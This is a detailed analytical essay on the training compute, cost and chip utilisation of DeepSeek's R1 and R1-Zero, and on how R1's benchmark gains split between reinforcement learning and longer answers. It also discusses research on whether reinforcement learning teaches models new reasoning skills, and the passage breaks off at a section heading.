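R1-Zero's training run had 30% more steps than Epoch AI estimated, but each step had 1/128 as many rollouts. The total number of rollouts was therefore about a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate.

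Epoch AI's guess may be wrong because it misread "batch size". DeepSeek's batch size of 512 for R1-Zero is the total number of rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions. If the 1,024 in *DeepSeekMath* was also a number of rollouts, each step there had 16 questions with 64 rollouts each. Epoch AI took the 1,024 to be questions and multiplied by 64, which would have counted every rollout 64 times.

Average rollout length is the least certain input in the new calculation. DeepSeek published it only as a curve. Epoch AI estimated from the January 2025 version of that curve that rollouts averaged about 4,000 tokens and reached about 8,000 by the end. That estimate covers only about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek doubled the length cap after step 8,200 and reports that answers became significantly longer at that point, so the average for the full run must be above 4,000. An average of 8,000 is a generous upper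 figure, because if the first 8,200 steps averaged 4,000 tokens, the remaining 2,200 would have to average about 23,000.

The factor of 8 could also be too high or too low. It is based on a typical token having 4,000 or 5,000 tokens before it. That fits an 8,000-token rollout, where the average token has 4,000 before it, but overstates the attention compute for a 4,000-token rollout. Going back to a factor of 6 would lower the result by a quarter.

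A larger adjustment raises the estimate. Epoch AI counts the forward pass that generates each token and the backward pass that trains on it. DeepSeek's software also runs each finished rollout through GRPO's reference model, then through the current model again, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from a fresh forward pass. Each of these extra passes adds about 2 operations per parameter, for a total of 12 instead of 8. The range for R1-Zero becomes 9.5 × 10²¹ to 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3% to 0.6% of V3's pretraining.

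Training R1 itself took additional compute, but DeepSeek has not disclosed enough about its first round of reinforcement learning to count the operations directly. If each GPU-hour spent training R1 and creating examples involved as much arithmetic as an R1-Zero GPU-hour, the total would be 46% higher than for R1-Zero alone. Even assuming 12 operations per parameter and 8,000 tokens per rollout, that total would be about 0.8% of the FLOP used to pretrain V3.

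By November 2025, two months after the *Nature* paper, Epoch AI had not revised its estimate, and its later article still carried the same number. The estimate was 50 to 100 times too high in FLOP, a large error by the standards Epoch AI applies elsewhere. *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, grades confidence in the database's figures, and the loosest grade allows for an error of about 31 times in either direction. The R1 estimate was much closer in dollars, at $1 million, or 3.4 times DeepSeek's total. Epoch AI had assumed far too many operations, but it had also assumed that the chips would run them at the speed of pretraining, which was too fast, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

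### How little arithmetic the chips did

Dividing R1-Zero's FLOP by its GPU-hours gives its utilisation. The 101,376 GPU-hours are 365 million seconds of chip time, so 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP comes to about 17 trillion operations per second on each chip, and 1.3 × 10²² comes to about 35 trillion. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek measured 385 trillion per chip during V3's pretraining. The chips therefore did useful arithmetic 11 to 22 times more slowly in reinforcement learning.

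An H800's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so R1-Zero's utilisation was 1.7% to 3.5%. Counting 12 operations per parameter raises this to 2.6% to 5.2%. V3's pretraining reached 39% on the same basis.

This utilisation is lower than analysts expected. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning would take as many GPU-hours as pretraining if utilisation were about 5% of the chip's higher 8-bit peak, which it thought too low to be realistic. Measured the same way, the disclosed settings imply a utilisation of 1.1% to 2.3%. Reinforcement learning still took far fewer GPU-hours than pretraining, but only because there was much less of it than Epoch AI had assumed.

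By 2026 analysts at Epoch AI were assuming lower utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a utilisation assumption to convert published FLOP into dollars for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its main text gives 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. But its appendix describes a distribution with its 10th percentile at 1% and its 90th at 10%, which puts the middle at about 3%. R1-Zero fits the appendix much better. With 8 operations per parameter, R1-Zero would have needed rollouts averaging about 11,500 tokens to reach even 5%. To reach 20% it would have needed about 46,000, which is above the cap that applied for most of the run.

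Chip-hours are a poor guide to how many FLOP reinforcement learning uses. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because converting hardware hours to FLOP requires assuming a utilisation rate, which it says is typically 30% to 50% for large training runs. Applying that range to R1-Zero's hours gives 1.1 × 10²³ to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 10 to 30 times too high.

Chip utilisation was low. R1-Zero generated and learned from 21 to 43 billion tokens, or about 60 to 120 tokens per second for each chip. In pretraining, each chip processed about 1,540 tokens per second.

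Pretraining is fast because the chip already has the whole text, so it can process thousands of tokens at once and use each parameter it loads from memory many times. In generation, the model needs each token before it can compute the next, so a chip has to load the same parameters again for every step. The usual remedy is to generate many answers at once. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time on 512 chips, which is only 16 per chip. Epoch AI had some reason to expect more efficient generation, because V3's compressed attention means that, unusually, arithmetic rather than memory limits it when it generates long texts. That advantage would have helped less with so few rollouts on each chip.

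DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create examples, which gives a rough idea of how fast generation can run outside the training loop. The reasoning examples it kept contain about 4.1 billion tokens, so each chip produced at least 225 tokens a second. The real speed was higher, because DeepSeek also generated wrong answers and discarded them. At 225 tokens a second, R1-Zero's rollouts would have taken 26,000 to 53,000 GPU-hours to generate. Training on them at pretraining speed would have taken another 4,000 to 8,000. That leaves 41,000 to 71,000 of the 101,000 GPU-hours unaccounted for. Training on very long texts is probably slower than pretraining, which would explain some of this time, but the chips must have been idle for much of it.

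Some of the waiting is for the longest rollouts. R1-Zero's run had 650 rounds of generation and lasted 198 hours, so a round took about 18 minutes on average, including the learning. At 50 tokens a second, a rollout of 4,000 tokens takes 80 seconds. One that reaches the cap of 32,768 takes 11 minutes, or 22 after DeepSeek raised the cap to 65,536. With more than 8,000 rollouts in a round, there is a good chance that at least one reaches the cap. If that happened in every round, the longest rollouts alone would account for 143 of the 198 hours. That figure is only an illustration, because DeepSeek generated the rollouts faster than 50 tokens a second if drafting several tokens ahead worked well.

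Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, list the time between the first and last rollouts finishing among the main reasons chips are underused in this kind of training. They add that it is hard to spread work evenly over the copies of the model that generate answers. After each update, the system also has to send new parameters to those copies, which may be connected differently from the chips that compute the updates.

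Moving models out of GPU memory between phases also takes time. Each round has three such phases (generation, running the reference model and learning), so the 650 rounds involve nearly 2,000 unloadings of a 671-billion-parameter model, plus the corresponding loading. DeepSeek does not report how long these transfers took.

In the learning phase, rollouts of very different lengths would normally have to be padded to form equal blocks, and chips would waste time processing the padding. DeepSeek reduced this waste by sorting the rollouts by length, packing them into fixed-size blocks with as little padding as possible, and giving every group of chips the same number of blocks. This saves time in the learning phase, which took a few thousand GPU-hours, but not in generation, which took much longer.

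R1's fine-tuning was a larger share of the compute in FLOP than in GPU-hours, because fine-tuning does more arithmetic per GPU-hour than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek ran the 4.3 billion tokens of examples through V3-Base two or three times. By the pretraining formula, this takes 1.9 × 10²¹ to 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 15% to 45% of the FLOP in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. At pretraining speed, it would take only about 2,000 GPU-hours, or 2% of the GPU-hours for R1-Zero. Epoch AI had dismissed the cost of this fine-tuning as negligible, which was right in GPU-hours and dollars, but the fine-tuning is a noticeable part of the FLOP used to make R1.

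Epoch AI's January price check also gives a different result now. At $1.10 per million tokens, DeepSeek would have charged a customer $23,000 to $47,000 for as much text as R1-Zero generated. The run cost $202,000 at rental prices, four to nine times as much. Some of the extra cost paid for the learning, but most of it came from running chips well below the efficiency of a commercial service.

### What the $294,000 leaves out

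The largest cost left out of the $294,000 is the pretraining of V3-Base, about $5.3 million at the same rental price. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly reported that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The Reuters story reported the $294,000 alongside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. Altman was talking about building a model from scratch, so the closer comparison is the combined figure for V3 and R1, about $5.9 million.

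DeepSeek's total also covers only the runs that led directly to R1. Before training the full-sized models, its researchers tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using Nvidia's older A100 chips, but they don't report how many hours those trials took. The cost table has no entries for the failed attempts to score individual reasoning steps or to use tree search. It also leaves out the comparison of GRPO with PPO, the run on Qwen2.5-32B, the tests of the language-consistency reward and the fine-tuning of the six smaller models released with R1.

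DeepSeek does not say whether the 41,000 GPU-hours for R1 include any of the work on the learned reward models. These models share R1's architecture, so they are as large as the model they help to train. For the helpfulness model, V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled to cancel out any position bias, and DeepSeek kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score. For the harmlessness model, DeepSeek used 106,000 questions with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

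Nor does the figure include pay for researchers and annotators, or the cost of running the programs that check answers, which GPU-hours don't capture.

Finally, the rent of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption. Denain and Wu use a range of $1.50 to $3.00, which would put the cost of R1's 147,000 GPU-hours at $220,000 to $440,000. DeepSeek also needed access to the chips, and SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated in early 2025 that it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, shared with the investment firm High-Flyer. About 10,000 of them were H800s. That many H800s provide 7.3 million GPU-hours in a month, fifty times what DeepSeek lists for R1, so the company had ample capacity for experiments not listed in the table. At the three other AI companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs accounted for less than half of spending on research computing.

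## What R1 gained, and how much came from longer answers

DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours to produce R1, which solves twice as many AIME problems as V3 and about as many as o1. R1 improved much less at software engineering and factual recall. It also writes far longer answers than a model that doesn't reason at length, so part of the improvement depends on extra compute every time someone uses it.

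### Scores against V3 and o1

DeepSeek published these scores in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Test | What it measures | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
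| Codeforces | Programming contests | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in existing software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several programming languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Chance has little effect on R1's mathematics and science scores because DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each AIME and GPQA question, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. It reported the share that were right, which estimates the chance that a single answer is right (pass@1). For Codeforces, it sampled 16 answers to each problem from ten contests and calculated the rating a human with those results would have.

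DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of testing the model itself, because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China. The scores are for the version of 17 December 2024, which scored higher on AIME than the 74% OpenAI had announced in September. Two companies rarely test in exactly the same way, so R1's lead of a fraction of a point on AIME and SWE-bench means very little, and I would not read much into the four-point gap on GPQA either. Differences in testing are less likely to explain the gaps of 8 points on Aider and 17 on SimpleQA.

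R1 avoids two thirds of V3's mistakes on AIME and 30% on GPQA, but only 12% on SWE-bench and 7% on both Aider and SimpleQA. On Codeforces, V3 ranked ahead of 59% of human contestants, and R1 ranked ahead of 96%.

R1 gained most on the kinds of question that DeepSeek had trained it on with automatic checks. It gained less on software engineering, even though programs can test bug fixes too. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that those tests take a long time to run and slow down training, which kept it from applying large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering. On factual recall, thinking longer can't supply an obscure date that the model never learned.

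Not every gain fits this pattern. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test in subjects from mathematics to law, and R1 beat V3 in all of them. The largest gain was in engineering, from 65.0% to 81.1%. Law scores rose more than mathematics scores, by 11.6 points compared with 9.3, although DeepSeek's checkable training questions covered only mathematics, programming, science and logic. Mathematics had less room to improve because V3 already scored 84.2% there. On an easier version of the test, gains in the humanities and social sciences surprised DeepSeek's researchers, who guessed that a long chain of thought helps the model understand the question.

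Other companies' reasoning models show similarly uneven gains. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on its tracked benchmarks. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. They were barely better at creative writing and at guessing where a photo was taken. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks mostly consist of closed questions with checkable answers, where reasoning models do best, so the average probably overstates their overall gains. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that showed faster progress were again mostly in programming and mathematics.

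Some of the AIME 2024 score could come from memorization, because the exam was public before V3's training text ended in July 2024. DeepSeek deleted any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases. So it also tested the models on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release. On average, V3 solved 3.3 of the 15 questions, R1 solved 11.3 and o1 solved 12.0. R1 scored 75% on questions it can't have seen, close to its 2024 score. V3 dropped much further, from 39% to 22%, though each question is worth almost seven percentage points.

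### What each training stage added

V3 is an imperfect baseline for measuring what reinforcement learning did, because some of its 39.2% on AIME may come from reasoning training. It had already been through its own post-training, and Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. R1-Zero's rise on AIME from 15.6% at the start of its run to 77.9% at the end is a better measure of what reinforcement learning can do for a raw base model.

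*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each of its four training stages:

| Test | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first reinforcement learning | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
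| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answers a judge model prefers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The later training stages added almost nothing to R1-Zero's ability in mathematics and science. R1 scored two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but four points lower on GPQA and nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. R1-Zero also scored slightly higher than o1 on GPQA.

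The later stages mostly made the model usable. R1-Zero followed fewer than half of the format instructions in IF-Eval, while R1 followed 83.3%, slightly less than V3's 86.1%. On AlpacaEval, the judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred R1-Zero's answers only a quarter of the time and R1's 87.6% of the time. DeepSeek showed the judge only the final answers, without the chain of thought, so that R1 would not benefit from length alone.

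DeepSeek made the cold-start model by fine-tuning V3-Base on a small set of worked examples, which raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. That gain is more striking than the first drop in the AIME row, from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0%. DeepSeek describes the drop as a partial loss of reasoning ability caused by the small size of the cold-start set, but the cold-start model never had R1-Zero's ability, because it was built from V3-Base. The second fine-tuning also started from V3-Base, and with about 800,000 examples it reached 78.1%, four points above the model that had written most of the reasoning examples.

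The later training stages clearly improved R1's reasoning in competitive programming. R1-Zero's Codeforces rating of 1444 was only about 300 points above V3's, while R1's is nearly 900 above. The last round of reinforcement learning raised the rating by 283 points, almost half of the total gain from R1-Zero to R1. DeepSeek calls that round's improvement in mathematics and programming marginal, which is fair only for mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, R1-Zero already solved 98% of the easy problems, and R1 improved mainly on the medium ones, from 59% to 83%, and the hard ones, from 17% to 34%.

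### Accuracy and length during the R1-Zero run

DeepSeek also tracked R1-Zero's accuracy on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems that people have sorted into five difficulty levels. On levels 1 to 3, the model soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. Level 4 rose from about 78% to 95%, and level 5, the hardest, from about 55% to 90%. This fits with GRPO, which learns most from questions the model gets right about half the time. The levels are only a rough guide to what a model finds hard. At times R1-Zero did slightly better on levels 3 and 4 than on level 1. Level 1 has only 43 problems, so one or two geometry questions that the model kept missing were enough to lower its score.

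R1-Zero's rollouts grew steadily longer during the run, although DeepSeek neither prompted for length nor rewarded it. When DeepSeek doubled the length cap at step 8,200, the AIME score jumped along with the average length. This is good evidence that accuracy depended on length, but the reason is less clear. The model may have needed more room to finish hard problems, or it may have learned from long correct answers that the old cap would have cut off before they could earn a reward.

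R1-Zero hardly used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more often after step 8,000. DeepSeek's researchers present this as a moment when the model discovered a new way to reflect. Three people chose about ten reflective words, including "mistake" and "verify", which as a group became five to seven times as common over the run. The late increase in "wait" came at about the same time as the higher cap on answer length, and longer answers contain more of most words, so length may explain some of the increase.

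### How long R1 thinks

To measure how much R1 writes, DeepSeek tested it on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem. DeepSeek also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, like V3, answers without long reasoning. It solved 24.7% and wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem, about a twelfth as many.

R1 uses more tokens on harder problems. It used fewer than 7,000 on the easier competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and it needs fewer than 100 to add 1 and 1. Nobody programmed this adjustment. However, DeepSeek reports that R1 still overthinks some simple questions and sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning on hard ones.

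DeepSeek tested whether GPT-4o could catch up with R1 through majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer counts. Sixteen answers of 711 tokens come to about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 uses, yet voting over sixteen answers hardly improved GPT-4o's results on the competition problems. Voting over 64 answers raised its AIME 2024 score from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek's explanation is that the answers are independent, so none can build on or correct another, and a model that usually goes wrong mostly collects more wrong answers.

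Voting helps R1 because R1 is usually right. Taking the most common of 64 answers raises its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of the 64 answers is right on 90.0% of the problems (pass@64).

The comparison with GPT-4o is weak because GPT-4o isn't R1's base model. Giving V3-Base or V3 the same number of tokens as R1 would have been a fairer test. Majority voting is also a poor substitute for one long chain of thought. DeepSeek showed that a non-reasoning model can't match R1's score simply by answering more often.

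In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated model, R1-0528, that thinks for even longer. It used an average of 23,000 tokens per AIME problem, up from 12,000 for the original R1. DeepSeek credits the extra thinking for a rise in accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 70% to 87.5%. (The *Nature* supplement gives the original R1 75%, but it reports results out of 15 questions and may have used only one of that year's two exams.) Since the update also went through more training, the rise doesn't show how much longer thinking would have helped by itself.

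### Ord's split between training and answering

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of a reasoning model's improvement comes from writing longer answers rather than from better training. This distinction affects costs because a developer pays for reinforcement learning once and can spread the expense over every user, but pays for longer answers each time the model runs.

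Separating the two effects takes a base model, its reasoning version, and scores for the reasoning version at several answer lengths. Ord could not use DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which make a poor pair because of V3's mixed ancestry and the large amount of imitation in R1's training. He instead used two models from the American company Anthropic, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) with reasoning training added. Users can set how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet thinks, or turn its extended thinking off.

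For each benchmark, Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy against the average number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale. The points fell close to a straight line, so each doubling of length added about the same amount of accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plotted on the same chart, fell slightly below the line. Its vertical distance from the line is the gain from training when answer length is held equal, which Ord calls the "RL boost". The rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

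| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers were up to 30 times as long as the base model's, and on GPQA more than ten times.

Ord was partly responding to Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who had used the same data and found a roughly even split between training and longer answers. They asked how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement, and compared the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. They attributed any improvement with thinking off to training. But even with thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI mentioned as a source of uncertainty. Ord counted the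 extra tokens as longer answers, so his estimate of training's share is much smaller.

Ord's percentages are rough. Accuracy can't follow a straight line indefinitely because it must stay between 0 and 100%, and the line is least reliable on Mock AIME, where the base model starts close to zero. Ord says that curves that level off at both ends still show a much smaller gain from training than from longer answers. The bigger problem is that his estimates rest on one pair of models from one company, and on a guess about how they are related. Ord points out that if Anthropic made other improvements to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the true gain from reinforcement learning is even smaller, which would strengthen his case.

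### Why training and length are hard to separate

Ord accepts the obvious reply to his argument, that reinforcement learning is what makes the longer answers useful. In his account, the training teaches the model to make productive use of chains of thought up to 30 times as long. So the disagreement is largely about whether to count the gains from longer answers as gains from training, and that depends on what one wants to know.

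Ord measures the effect of training at the base model's short length, where it is worth 6 points on MATH. One could also measure it at the long length, by estimating how well the base model would do if it wrote 30 times as much. If the extra length didn't help the base model at all, training would account for all 34 points. DeepSeek's test with GPT-4o suggests that a model without such training gains little from extra tokens, at least when it uses them for separate attempts. The training gain on MATH is therefore 6 points or close to 34, depending on which length is held fixed, so the total can't be divided into one fixed share for training and another for length.

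Ord's number is the right one for estimating what happens if a company won't pay for longer answers. The other number is the one to use for judging whether R1's reinforcement learning was worth the money, because without that training DeepSeek would have had no long chains of thought worth running.

A later release from DeepSeek suggests that training can also improve a model that doesn't think at length. In March 2025 the company updated V3's chat model, and Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324* reports that its AIME score rose from 39.6% to 59.4% and its GPQA score from 59.1% to 68.4%. These gains closed about half of the gap to R1 on AIME and three quarters on GPQA. Ord's method might still attribute part of these gains to length if the updated model writes longer answers.

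*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, raises a different objection. Models may use more compute because people give them bigger tasks, just as a bigger job takes a person longer. On this view, greater compute use should count as inference scaling only if it rises relative to the cost of a human doing the same task. The piece illustrates the argument with invented data, and its author suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from models taking on bigger tasks.

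The objection is weak when applied to R1's benchmark scores, because an AIME problem is the same size for V3 and R1. R1 costs more per problem, but the amount is tiny compared with the cost of a person's time. AIME contestants have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes per problem. R1 uses an average of 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, which cost less than three cents at DeepSeek's price of $2.19 per million output tokens.

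### What one answer costs, and when serving outweighs training

The pretraining formula needs only a small change to give the compute for one R1 answer. Answering takes no backward pass, so only the 4 operations per active parameter that Epoch AI assigned to generating each token remain:

8,793 tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 4 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

If V3 answered in 711 tokens, as GPT-4o did on the same problems, it would need about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP. This assumes 2 operations per active parameter per token, because attention adds little computation in such a short text. R1's answer is about 12 times as long and takes about 25 times as many operations.

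R1's answers also take little chip time. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek averages 1,850 output tokens per second on each H800. At that speed, an average answer to a competition problem takes 4.8 seconds of one chip's time, which costs about a quarter of a cent at $2 an hour.

The table below shows how many such answers R1 must generate to use as much compute as its training did. The FLOP figure for R1's training is the high estimate, about 0.8% of the FLOP used to pretrain V3.

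| Training to match | FLOP | Answers needed, by FLOP | GPU-hours | Answers needed, by GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's training on top of V3-Base | 2.8 × 10²² | 21 million | 147,000 | 111 million |
| The same plus V3's pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 billion | 2.81 million | 2.1 billion |

The two counts for R1's own training differ by a factor of five because DeepSeek's chips did far less useful arithmetic per hour during reinforcement learning than when serving customers. The counts nearly agree for pretraining, which used the chips efficiently.

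Everyday questions need shorter answers than competition problems, so the break-even number of answers is higher for them, but DeepSeek's service still reaches it quickly. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI*, over one 24-hour period in early 2025 the company's models read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, using an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each. That is about 43,500 GPU-hours a day for V3 and R1 together. At that rate, the service takes less than three and a half days to use as many GPU-hours as R1's entire training, and about nine weeks to use as many as R1's training and V3's pretraining combined.

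## Why so little reinforcement learning was enough

Reinforcement learning raised V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% using well under 1% of the FLOP that V3's pretraining took. There are three possible explanations, and all could be true at once. V3-Base may already have been able to solve most of these problems, so training only had to make it reliable. It may also have been good enough at the start to earn rewards often, which makes learning fast. DeepSeek's critics say the company took some of the ability from OpenAI's models.

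### What a base model can solve in 256 tries

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. It used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right. The mathematics tests used Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and there were similar tests on programming and on problems with images. On every benchmark, the trained model did better when each model had one try. The base model caught up and then overtook it when k reached the tens or hundreds.

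In the most controlled of these tests, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the chance that a single answer was right, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by five percentage points.

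Both results follow from how pass@k works. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises p from 1% to 50%, pass@1 becomes fifty times higher, but pass@256 can rise by at most eight points. On this view, reinforcement learning turns rare successes into common ones. That is still a large practical gain, because someone with 256 different answers usually can't tell which one is right.

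On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems given enough tries. The trained version could solve 19, all of which the base model could also solve. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model couldn't and failed to solve four that the base model could.

Lucky guesses inflate the mathematics results. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the most that Yue and colleagues allowed, would include the right answer at least once 64% of the time. To check for this, they read the reasoning behind the rarest successes by hand. The base model solved seven AIME problems in fewer than 5% of its tries. Yue and colleagues set one aside as ambiguous and found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the other six. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a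 program has to pass a full set of tests.

Even so, one of the two sample solutions that they print as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. More importantly, the model twice reaches an impossible result, writes that there must be an error and starts again. DeepSeek had described this kind of self-correction as something R1-Zero developed during reinforcement learning, but a much smaller base model already did it occasionally.

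The study shows how much unused ability a base model can have. After 150 steps of training, the 7-billion-parameter model was right on 25% of single tries, 44 points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries. The trained model could therefore have improved much more without learning to solve any problem the base model couldn't.

It is less certain that the same is true of V3-Base. The longest run in the table used about 460,000 rollouts, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million, and V3-Base is a much larger model. Yue and colleagues found that sampling 32 answers to each question during training, rather than 8, raised pass@128 somewhat, and they left open whether much more training would eventually take a model past its base. A useful test for R1 would be to compare its pass@64 on AIME, which is 90.0%, with V3-Base's.

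### Old skills in new combinations

Yue and colleagues used ordinary mathematics and programming benchmarks, and nobody outside the companies that trained the base models knows how many similar problems were in the pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this uncertainty by inventing a task. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by reordering or filtering it, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. They first taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does. Then they hid the definitions and used GRPO to train the model on problems that apply two functions in a row, rewarding only the right final string.

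The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning. The model had practised only on chains of two functions, but its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. When Yuan and colleagues trained with single functions instead, accuracy on those reached about 90% but stayed near zero on chains of three or more, so the model had to practise combining functions to get better at it.

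The same starting model, trained by imitation on correct solutions to the same two-function problems, reached only 15% on new chains of two, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning. It never got above 2.6% on chains of three. This may be because imitation shows the model only correct solutions, whereas GRPO also makes wrong ones less probable.

Yuan and colleagues call the conclusion of Yue's group a "reranking illusion". They argue that reinforcement learning puts little pressure on a model to learn anything new where the base model already has a high pass@k, and that averaging over easy and hard problems hides the cases where the model does learn something new. Their own gains came on problems the base model almost never solved.

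Much of this dispute is about what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues include new combinations of known steps. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) apply a stricter test, which is whether reinforcement learning ever produces a way of reasoning that is new to the model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with scrambled number symbols. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version learned only to work forwards through the steps, another only backwards, and a third was trained on both methods, assigned to problems at random.

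All three versions began reinforcement learning with similar scores, about 80% on short problems. On longer problems, the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. The version trained on both methods rose above 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a new method appear, although the model got better at carrying out the methods it had. A base model trained on solutions to many kinds of problem has many methods to choose from, and learning to choose well takes far less training than learning the methods.

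Other work from 2026 is divided. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, agree with Yuan's group after experiments in an artificial grammar where they knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, find the opposite in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters that write programs to transform grids. Supervised fine-tuning taught these models to combine operations, and reinforcement learning preserved that ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) suggests why results differ. In a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on puzzles raised pass@32 on hard olympiad mathematics by 7 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning added another 6 but made the model less likely to form hypotheses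 and backtrack. A bonus for unusual correct answers restored these habits and added 7 more points. Training that makes answers more uniform can lower pass@k even while it teaches something useful.

### From zero to 100%, with partial credit

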